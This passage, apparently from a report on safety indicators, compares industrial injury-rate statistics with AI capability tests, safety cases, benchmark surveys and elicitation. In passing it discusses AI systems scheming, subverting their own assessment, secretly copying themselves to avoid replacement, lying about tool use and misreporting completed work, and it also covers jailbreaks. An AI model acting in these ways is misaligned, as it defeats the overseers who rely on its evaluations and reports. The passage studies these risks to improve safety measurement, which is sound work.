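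The correlations are too weak to show that non-fatal trouble protects passengers. There were few major airlines, and with ten, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance. The differences in death risk between airlines were also largely due to chance, so no indicator could correlate well with them. Over the slightly longer period from 1987 to 1996, the big national airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers. USAir had the worst record, with a risk about five times that of the others combined. But in the previous decade its risk had been about a fifth of theirs, and Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance that some airline would do as badly as USAir even if all were equally safe.

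Yorio and colleagues list other negative findings. In construction, researchers have linked efforts to push low injury numbers towards zero with a greater likelihood of deaths. Another study found that US states with high workplace death rates mostly had low rates of non-fatal injury. One explanation is that pressure to show good numbers leads people to hide problems, which then grow.

A simpler explanation is that injuries are easier to hide than deaths. If employers in one state record only half of their injuries, that state will have a lower injury rate than others where the work is equally dangerous, but the same death rate. *Take with a large pinch of salt*, by the safety specialist Dom Cooper, collects estimates of underreporting. British figures suggest that workers fail to report between 57% and 80% of incidents, and that employers report only about half of what they should to the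 regulator. The American rate counts injuries that need medical treatment but not those that need only first aid, so companies can also improve their figures by classing borderline cases as first aid.

National trends agree with these comparisons but are hard to interpret. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the US recordable injury rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 people died at work in 2016, the most in eight years. The number of deaths depends on how many people are working, and under-reporting could explain some of the fall in injuries. Still, if minor injuries and deaths shared most of their causes, a fall of nearly two thirds in the injury rate should have come with a clear fall in deaths.

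### How much of an injury rate is chance

An injury rate could be a poor predictor simply because it contains so much random variation. The best-known study of this is by a team from universities and the construction industry. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, treated each hour of work as a separate trial with a tiny, constant chance of a recordable injury. (TRIR is the recordable injury rate.) They then calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true long-run rate in about 95% of such calculations. For rare events, their formula reduces to

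(200,000 ÷ H) × [k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)]

where k is the number of injuries and H the number of hours worked. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours would report a rate of 1.0. The formula gives an interval from 0.18 to 5.66, so the true rate could be excellent or terrible. If the company has two injuries the next year, its reported rate doubles, but the new interval of 0.55 to 7.29 overlaps most of the old one. And a company whose true rate is 1.0 has a 37% chance of getting through 200,000 hours with no injuries at all, without having improved anything.

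Larger workforces give narrower ranges. A site with 20 injuries in 4 million hours also has a rate of 1.0, and its interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.54. A manager there could not tell from one year's figures whether a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 was due to chance. Hallowell and colleagues calculated that a company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

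These results follow from arithmetic and need no data from real companies. They assume that injuries are independent, which is a simplification, since one bad accident may hurt several people and a neglected site may have many injuries in a row. Such clusters would usually make the injury rate even noisier.

The team also analysed ten construction companies' monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours worked. They fitted a model to each company's past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that the injury rate is "96–98% random" and that its trends have no discernible association with deaths.

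The first conclusion means only that the best model rarely predicted the observed rate, succeeding in 2% to 4% of trials. This is a hard test for any count of rare events. Nobody can reliably predict a single coin toss, but enough tosses will show whether the coin is biased. Hallowell and colleagues also found that injury rates had reasonable predictive power once they had at least 100 months of data. The rate must therefore contain some lasting information about a company, even though a single year of data shows little of it.

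The finding about deaths is harder to assess because the article does not give the number of deaths, the size of the estimated association or its range of uncertainty. "No discernible association" could mean that the researchers ruled out all but a tiny link, or that they had data on too few deaths to detect a large one.

The amount of data also cannot be right. The article refers to 3.26 trillion hours of work, over 17 years in its summary and 15 in its text. At 2,000 hours a year each, that would require about 96 million full-time workers over 17 years or 109 million over 15. Ten construction companies could not employ that many people. The Construction Industry Institute received safety figures from 61 organisations covering 1.9 billion hours in 2024, less than a hundredth of the annual total implied for Hallowell's ten companies. The peer-reviewed version by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues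 (2021) repeats the 3.26 trillion figure, and the trade publication Construction Dive gives a rounded version of it.

The intended figure may be 3.26 billion hours. Over 15 years, that is about 109,000 workers, or 11,000 per company, which is believable. The mistake would not affect the confidence intervals, since those use invented examples, but it would greatly weaken the result about deaths. If 10 in every 100,000 full-time workers die each year, 3.26 trillion hours would include about 163,000 deaths, enough to detect even a very weak association. With 3.26 billion hours, there would be about 163 deaths, or roughly one per company per year, and the researchers could miss a moderate association.

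Cooper, who did not name this study, was more cautious about whether injury rates predict deaths. He wrote that the belief that they don't is less clear-cut than some people say, and he cited the mining research as strong evidence that they do. His main objection is to bias in the figures, which, unlike random variation, does not shrink as a company accumulates more hours of work. If a company hides half of its injuries, its rate will be misleading however long it keeps counting.

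### Noisy, uncorrelated or misleading

Critics of injury rates often treat three claims as one: that the rates are noisy, that they are unrelated to major accidents, and that they mislead people who rely on them. The evidence for the first claim is strong. At small and medium-sized workplaces, most year-to-year changes in the rate are too small to distinguish from chance, and under-reporting adds further error.

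Nobody has established the second claim. Elliott and colleagues found no clear link at chemical plants, but their data included few serious accidents. The mining studies found small positive links with later deaths, and the airline study found negative correlations that could easily be due to chance. Hallowell's team and the mining researchers studied deaths at work, which mostly involve one person at a time. Only Elliott's team studied accidental chemical releases, and even their serious category included evacuations and property damage much less severe than Texas City. The data are consistent with no relationship between injury rates and process disasters, or with a weak one in either direction.

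The third claim doesn't depend on the second, because an indicator can be correlated with danger and still mislead people who expect too much of it. About 4.9% of the matched chemical facilities had an accident of the more serious kind within five years. If a low injury rate went with odds a fifth lower than this average, a facility with a low rate would still have a risk of about 4.0%, and a manager who took the rate as proof that the danger was under control would overlook most of it. Similarly, a capability score could track danger fairly well across many AI models and still give false reassurance about one of them. None of these studies recorded managers' decisions, so they can't show whether managers misread injury rates. The evidence for that comes from accident investigations, such as the testimony from Texas City.

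## What makes a safety indicator valid, in plants and in AI

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who wrote about Longford, argued in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that BP's injury rate was a poor guide at Texas City because it measured a different hazard. He disagreed with parts of the Baker Panel's report, which said BP had looked backward when it should have looked ahead. That criticism relies on a distinction safety specialists often make between lagging indicators, such as injury rates, which count harm or failures after they happen, and leading indicators, which give warning beforehand.

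### The right hazard

Most injuries and deaths at a plant come from personal safety hazards, so injury figures mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safely an airline flies by its lost-time injury rate. Replacing BP's injury rate with a leading indicator of the same hazards, such as the share of workers trained to use ladders, would still have given its managers no information about an overfilled tower.

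The Baker Panel's advice supports Hopkins. The main indicator it recommended was a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and injuries from process accidents. These are all lagging measures, but they concern the hazard that destroyed the unit at Texas City.

### Three things to count

In 2006 the UK's Health and Safety Executive published a guide to process safety indicators. A company that follows it lists the controls, such as alarms, that are meant to keep a hazard from causing an accident, and chooses indicators for each one. Hopkins sorted the guide's indicators into three types. He wrote only about industrial plants, so the AI examples in the table extend his scheme.

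| Type | What it counts | Example in a plant | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety activity done | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of planned red-team exercises finished before release |
| B | Failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Share of test attacks that get past a misuse filter |
| C | Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail in normal operation | Number of real attacks that get past the filter |

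The guide is inconsistent about which of these are leading and which are lagging. Under its formal definition, an alarm's failure in a routine test is a leading indicator, but its distinction between inputs and outcomes would make the same failure a lagging one. Hopkins thought the labels hardly mattered as long as the numbers showed whether the controls worked.

Counts of safety activity (type A) are the least direct indicators. Whether a plant tests its alarms on time doesn't show how many of them work. Managers can also raise the count by doing the work less thoroughly, and they are more tempted to do so when their pay depends on the count. Hopkins ranked failures in use (type C) highest, because in each one a potential accident got past at least one barrier.

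A count of events is a useful safety indicator only if the events happen often enough. Suppose a well-run plant has a major accident once every 200 years on average, and a badly run plant has one every 20 years. The well-run plant has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a major accident, but the badly run plant still has a 61% chance. Ten years without one is therefore only weak evidence that a plant is well run.

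Hopkins recommends moving to earlier events in the chain "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences". A single refinery has too few explosions to give a rate, but Texas City had hundreds of losses of containment (leaks) a year, so its managers could have counted those and gone back no further. If leaks had been rare too, they could have counted alarms that failed tests, and then checked whether anyone did the tests. Each step back provides more data but adds an assumption, for example that plants with more failed alarms have more leaks.

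Which indicator to use also depends on scale. A single site may go many years without a death, but a whole industry has enough deaths to calculate a meaningful rate. Hopkins gives the example of China's coal mines, where he said well over 10,000 miners died each year. If the mines carried out more safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, the extra audits would not show that safety had improved.

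This rule applies to statistical indicators, and some warnings are too unusual to track statistically. Before the explosion at Longford, the plant had an odd cold-temperature incident that would have been useless as a performance indicator, but Hopkins thought Esso should have acted on it anyway.

AI-enabled biological weapons have caused no catastrophes to count. At a service with millions of users, attacks that get past a misuse filter may well be common enough to give a rate, and by Hopkins's rule they would be a better indicator than any earlier event. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no record of that model's failures in use, so it has to rely on tests and on the record of earlier models, which may have had different abilities.

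### Capability is more like a full tank

A capability score measures a hazard rather than a control, so it doesn't fit any of Hopkins's types. The closest industrial equivalent is the quantity of dangerous chemicals at a site, which Elliott and colleagues used to build their hazard score for chemical plants.

Capability tests have an advantage over injury rates because they can measure something that harm requires. A plant with no flammable liquid cannot have a vapour cloud explosion, whatever the state of its valves. Similarly, a model that cannot write working attack code cannot carry out a cyberattack that depends on writing it. A major accident does not require earlier injuries, as the overfilled tower at Texas City showed.

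Developers call this kind of reasoning an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer describes how a model might contribute to an attack, naming an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses safe stand-in tasks, such as contests in which players break into practice systems, and tries to show that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

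The template concentrates on the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It also states its assumptions as separate claims that need their own evidence, including that the tasks and test conditions represent real attacks. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for these the inability argument depends on monitoring the system and the wider threat after release, as Goemans and colleagues propose.

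Some AI systems cause harm by doing their job badly, so low capability isn't always reassuring. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its apparent accuracy in internal tests gave false reassurance, because it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for it.

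### After the score reaches its ceiling

A simple product shows why a low capability score can be so informative and a high one so uninformative:

expected harm = capability × attempt × safeguard failure × harm

Capability here is the probability that the system can do what the failure pathway requires. Attempt is the probability that, if the system can do this, a person tries to use it to do so or the system tries unprompted. The probability that it tries unprompted is its propensity. Safeguard failure is the probability that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and harm is the average damage when one does.

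The attempt and safeguard factors cannot exceed 1, so expected harm cannot exceed capability × harm. If capability is close to zero, a developer can be reassured without knowing anything about the users or the safeguards. If capability is 1, this limit is the full harm, and how far expected harm falls below it depends on the attempt and safeguard factors. The invented figures below are for one year and a harm of 1,000 deaths.

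| System | Capability | Attempt | Safeguard failure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably incapable, no safeguards | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Capable, few attempts, strong safeguards | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Capable, more attempts, weaker safeguards | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 |

A perfect capability test would give the two capable systems the same score, although one has 100 times the expected harm of the other. The probably incapable system would get the most reassuring score, although its expected harm is 50 times that of the well-guarded capable system.

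Real factors are less separate than this. A more capable model may attract more attackers and be better at getting round safeguards, so a rise in capability can increase the other factors. A model that gets full marks on a test may also still be improving at things the test does not cover.

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its safety framework in February, wrote that its models already pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It could therefore "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", but passing the tests was not strong evidence that risks were high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

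Much the same happened with autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that models had scored too close to full marks for the results to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Evaluators still judge models unable to do more demanding work. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It also found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

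As capability tests become less reassuring, developers have to base their safety arguments on the other factors. In its August risk report, Anthropic made separate claims about whether its models have strong covert capabilities, how much harm to expect from their known misalignment, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The September release of Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same shift in cybersecurity. Anthropic saw no indication that the model could develop new offensive techniques, but it temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) because of the model's capabilities.

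It is easy to confuse a system's ability to cause harm with its tendency to do so. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) separates the two. It treats capability tests as evidence about how likely an unacceptable outcome is if the system is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and not as evidence about whether it schemes. By contrast, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes refusal training among the reasons for calling a system incapable of serious harm. But a model that refuses may still have the ability, and someone who obtains a copy may be able to train the refusals away.

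### What a clean record can rule out

Developers can also test propensities and safeguards. Suppose a system goes through 300 trials without a harmful failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by setting this probability to 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

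For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%, so the clean record is good evidence against a failure rate of 5% but not against any rate below 1%.

A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass this test 99.7% of the time (0.99999 to the power of 300). With a million uses a day, it would still fail about ten times a day. The developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000. Ten failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but could be a disaster if they were usable answers to someone building a weapon.

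These figures assume that test conditions match use. Three hundred prompts that reword the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, and ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If 1% of real uses are long conversations and the system fails in half of them, it could pass a test of short conversations any number of times and still fail 5,000 times a day. Something like this happened with Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which went wrong in long conversations. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its developers evidently had not anticipated more than a handful of turns.

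Attackers deliberately break the assumption by searching for inputs where it fails. They can also keep trying, so a model's failure in every test is weaker evidence that it can't do the task. If a model fails at a dangerous task 300 times out of 300, its success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker needs only one if success is easy to recognise, as when a piece of attack code either works or doesn't.

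### The dispute over inability arguments

Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because it is the simplest and best understood argument for safety, and they reported in 2024 that developers largely relied on it. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues gave arguments based on dangerous capability tests their top rating for maximum strength. If a system really is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it is safe even when anyone can download it and remove its restrictions, a case that no argument based on the developer's own safeguards covers.

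Clymer and colleagues also gave inability arguments their lowest rating for how well they would hold up as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. In the meantime, they recommend showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails those too, a modest flaw in the test or a later improvement in technique is less likely to change the conclusion. This supports inability arguments well for weak models, but does little to support a judgement that a model is just below a threshold.

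A more recent safety case relies less on inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on an earlier case from Google DeepMind and lists the objections that could defeat it. Many would defeat an argument based on inability alone but matter less in the new version, which relies heavily on safeguards. One objection is that two of the inability claims rely on the same method, testing with stand-in tasks. If each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be 1%. If a single flaw in the method would undermine both, that chance could be close to 10%.

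*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews five companies' frameworks published up to March 2025 and argues that developers are far too confident. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though it notes that essays in this series do not speak for the whole institute. The essay objects that several frameworks treat a test result as the model's actual ability instead of a lower bound, and that none deals adequately with false negatives. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues likewise write that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Collman and colleagues add that an AI system, unlike the systems that engineers assess in mature industries, might actively subvert its own assessment.

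They also want developers to publish numerical estimates of total risk, including the risk from unidentified dangers. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and the numbers would suggest more rigour than exists. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess. Rough numbers would at least show which factor an argument depends on, as the invented figures above do, and readers could challenge them. But writing down a guessed probability adds no evidence for it, and a precise-looking total could itself give false reassurance.

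Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. Its 2026 framework requires regular reports that assess overall risk and explain why the company is going ahead, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They also point out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and that the reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

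Narayanan and Kapoor think that risk arises mainly from how people deploy AI, so testing a model in isolation may reveal little about safety. One study they discuss measured how well models could persuade people, but participants stood to lose at most a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that they could give to charity. That is weak evidence about whether a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal passwords or install malware. The email can look like any other work message, and the malicious part is the link or attachment, which the model may never see. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email filters.

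They still want teams to test capabilities and give early warning of what attackers can now do, so that others can prepare defences. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Given those exceptions, the two sides differ mostly in emphasis.

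For a model that is already capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis seems right, because differences in risk then depend on who uses the model and what safeguards they face. Their emphasis is less reassuring if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, because the developer can then no longer monitor users or block their requests. The remaining protections are defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks on people who order biological materials, and any real limits on what the model can do.

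## Surveys of what AI benchmarks measure

Anyone who cites a benchmark in a safety argument assumes that it measures what its name suggests. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. BP's injury rate, for example, had very little construct validity as a measure of process safety. Several research teams have checked AI benchmarks for low construct validity by reading the papers that introduce them.

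In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether one model's lead was due to chance. The team made eight recommendations, starting with a clear definition of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

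### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

A review first published in January 2026 looked only at safety benchmarks. The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for titles and abstracts that combined "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark and classified the rest in batches. After 160 benchmarks they stopped finding new kinds of practice, but they continued to 210 to make sure.

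| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, prewritten set of data | 89% |
| Tests only risks that researchers already know about | 81% |
| Reduces results mainly or entirely to pass or fail | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 68% |
| Does not state explicitly which risks it is meant to uncover | 66% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
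| Grades how severe a failure is | 17% (36 benchmarks) |
| Justifies its severity grades | 7% (14 benchmarks) |

The reviewers describe their counts as indicative. Given their rule for stopping, they had probably seen most kinds of practice, but their percentages may not hold for all safety benchmarks. Their search also found many tests of offensive language and stereotypes, but it could easily have missed the hacking and biology tests that developers run before a release, because these are often never published as benchmark papers. The figures therefore describe published safety benchmarks better than they describe the evidence behind a judgement like the one on Mythos 5.2.

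The 81% figure is partly a result of benchmarks using fixed questions, because nobody can write a question about a danger that nobody has thought of. It becomes a problem when a developer treats a good score as evidence about dangers the benchmark doesn't test. The reviewers recommend open-ended exploration to look for such dangers.

Pass-or-fail scoring discards useful information, and it is easier to avoid. In a May 2026 test of 18 leading models, nine tended to hedge and then help with dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A count of refusals does not capture this behavior. It also gives a model the same credit for turning away a legitimate biologist as for turning away an attacker. Grok 4.20 was the best of the 18 at distinguishing between levels of danger but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

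### Adding frequency and severity

A benchmark's failure rate also leaves out how often people make the kind of request it tests. The reviewers propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the estimates of how common each category is come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

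| Category | Benchmark requests refused | Share of real requests | Expected harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |

GPT-4o refused about half of the benchmark's requests in each of the last two categories, but the formula predicts about seven times as many harmful answers involving sexual content as in the other category, because users ask for it much more often.

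One table in the January version does not follow the formula, which gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content. In a later version, the sexual-content and violence columns of a table covering 20 models are correct. Sexual content is about 5 to 14 times as frequent as violence for every model, so the mistake does not undermine the argument, although the reviewers slightly overstate the gap for some models when they call it an order of magnitude.

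The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests, which may be wrong if real users disguise what they want. WildChat's users also agreed to have their conversations published, which someone planning an attack would be unlikely to do. The estimates are probably least reliable for the rarest and most serious kinds of misuse.

Frequency also says nothing about severity. If an answer about violence or extremism did ten times as much harm on average as one with sexual content, violence would be the larger problem for GPT-4o. The reviewers acknowledge this and add severity in a rough estimate of what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a company in a year. They multiply five quantities:

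- a 0.6% failure rate on the benchmark
- a 1% share of requests that try to get round the safeguards
- a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment
- 3.65 million requests a year
- a typical court award of $31,591

The product is about $14,000, which the reviewers round to $10,000. They use the total share of attempts to bypass safeguards because they have no figure for the share that concerned copyright.

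Using the typical award also makes the estimate too low as an average. The reviewers averaged the logarithms of past awards, which gives little weight to the largest ones. Their figures suggest that these logarithms follow a bell curve. If so, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is roughly $180,000. The same mistake could be far worse for catastrophic harms, because most of the expected damage may come from events too rare to appear in the data.

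The later version of the review also includes a small benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The reviewers still estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assumed that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. These are rough estimates of exposure and do not count actual cases of harm.

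### How a benchmark can mislead its user

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, listed 57 ways a benchmark can lead someone to a wrong or unsupported conclusion about a model. One is that developers can run the test as often as they like and tune their model to it. Another is that the benchmark's creators used a language model to write the questions, which may favour that model. The team also listed 196 precautions against these failures and used them in a scoring system, BenchRisk, to score 26 well-known benchmarks.

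Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and each precaution reduces one or both by some fraction. For example, unlimited test runs have a severity of 0.8. A benchmark that restricts them reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the benchmark scores the difference, 0.56. The reductions multiply, so two precautions that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. The team adds up the points for each of five qualities and converts each total to a scale from 0 (no known risk reduced) to 100 (all known risk removed).

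| Quality | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the test covers the use it claims to cover |
| Intelligibility | Whether users can understand the results |
| Consistency | Whether repeated tests give similar results |
| Correctness | Whether the results are biased |
| Longevity | Whether the test stays useful over time |

Longevity scores were the lowest. Twenty-four of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less, and six scored 0. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 70 for correctness and 5 for longevity. Academic researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets the questions leak into training data. Other researchers have studied this problem experimentally. Keeping the questions private protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes.

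Many benchmark creators also made overly broad claims about what their benchmarks covered. Sixteen benchmarks had no precaution against defining their task so broadly that no set of questions could cover it adequately. Creators could easily fix this by making narrower claims.

The scores depend heavily on judgement. When five members of the team independently assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The highest average score, 74, went to AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, which at least one of the BenchRisk researchers had helped to create. The researchers disclose this, and AILuminate's precautions may well be better than most. But they estimated the weights themselves and did not calibrate them against cases in which a benchmark had misled someone.

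McGregor and colleagues compared their scores with BetterBench, an earlier rating of benchmark quality, and found no significant relationship, which they attribute to the two systems measuring different things. They also compared the scores with how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on a private set of reasoning puzzles that had scored well for longevity, but seven benchmarks are too few to show that the longevity score predicts anything. Even a benchmark that stays difficult for years may be a poor guide to harm.

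### Safety scores that rise with capability

A well-run benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. Models that do well on one ordinary benchmark tend to do well on others, so the researchers could combine many scores into a single number that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. That number also explained much of the variation in scores on many safety benchmarks.

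A developer could therefore improve a safety score just by training a larger model, and present this as progress on safety. The larger model might also be better at helping an attacker, in which case the score would look more reassuring as the danger grew. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities should also rise with general capability, but they are less open to this misreading because developers treat the rise as a warning.

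An accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, recommends that anyone who proposes a new safety test report how strongly its scores correlate with capability. It also recommends separating concepts that a single test may combine. For example, a test of truthfulness may combine knowledge of the right answer, honesty, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and a more capable model can know more of the answers without being more honest.

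A high correlation between a safety benchmark's scores and general capability is a reason to look for separate evidence that safety has improved, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark measures only capability. The companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training. And if greater capability does make a model safer in some respect, scores on a valid test of that respect should rise with capability.

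A comparison by two OpenAI researchers raises a similar doubt about newer tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked another model to find misbehaviour in the responses. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates long, artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. The 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97).

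This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. Everyday misbehaviour might be a good guide to serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, common failures such as making up facts might dominate Petri's overall score, so that both methods mostly measure the general quality of a model's behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Newer models might also be better on both measures, which could produce a strong correlation even if the two kinds of misbehaviour had different causes. Until someone can tell these explanations apart, a good overall Petri score is weak evidence that a model is free of rare, dangerous behaviour.

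### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One tells the model it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers provide little evidence of how the same model would behave as an agent, which is a claim about propensities rather than capabilities.

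They argue that a developer must make two assumptions to draw conclusions about an agent from such answers. The first is that the model's answers indicate how it will behave inside a scaffold, the software that supplies an agent with information and turns its output into actions. The second is that good behaviour in some situations indicates good behaviour in the rest. The paper focuses on the scaffold because other researchers have paid it less attention.

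Its main example concerns a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model would read that its developer plans to retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then say whether it would. A real agent at the company might instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a software update and a list of files. Before it faced any choice, the agent would have to work out for itself that the update meant its own replacement and that it could make a copy. It could then take any of thousands of actions instead of answering yes or no.

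The differences could make an agent either more or less dangerous than its answers suggest. A model that promises to behave well might do something harmful after hours of work on a difficult task, while one that says it would copy itself might never notice a chance to do so. The argument therefore shows that good answers are insufficient evidence of safety, not that the agents are unsafe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case against the scaffold assumption as preliminary and the question as open. Psychologists also can't assume that answers to an extraversion questionnaire match behavior, so they check whether people with high scores behave in more extraverted ways.

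Sheahan and Carroll made a comparable check for chatbots, using real conversations instead of questionnaires. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models write a new final response to each, and measured the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from invented facts to answers about biological weapons. They compared these rates with estimates from private ChatGPT conversations, using at least about 200,000 for each model.

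The old public conversations predicted the private rates fairly well. On average, the predictions were off by a factor of about 3.6, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The true rates varied by a factor of about 10,000, so the predictions are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to show whether a model meets a strict limit. The average error was about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, which included lying about the use of tools and misrepresenting whether work was complete. Few WildChat conversations involve that sort of work.

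This result supports the concern about agents, although it doesn't directly test whether questionnaire answers predict what agents do. It also compares a test with behaviour in use, which reviews of benchmark design cannot do. A review can find that a benchmark covers few risks or ignores severity, but researchers would also need records of harm to find out whether a better design would have predicted it. The ChatGPT comparison doesn't have those records either, because a model graded both sets of conversations and nobody recorded what users did with the answers.

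## Experiments showing when a low score understates capability

An AI system's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get a good performance out of it. Researchers call this effort elicitation. It covers the wording of the prompt, the tools the system can use, the number of attempts, the computing budget for each, and sometimes further training or help from another system. A bad choice on any of these can give a capable system a low score.

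In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A capability score is therefore a lower bound. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, someone with better tools or more money might get it to solve more. Researchers can estimate how much more by changing either the tools or the budget while keeping the model the same.

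### Prompts and tools

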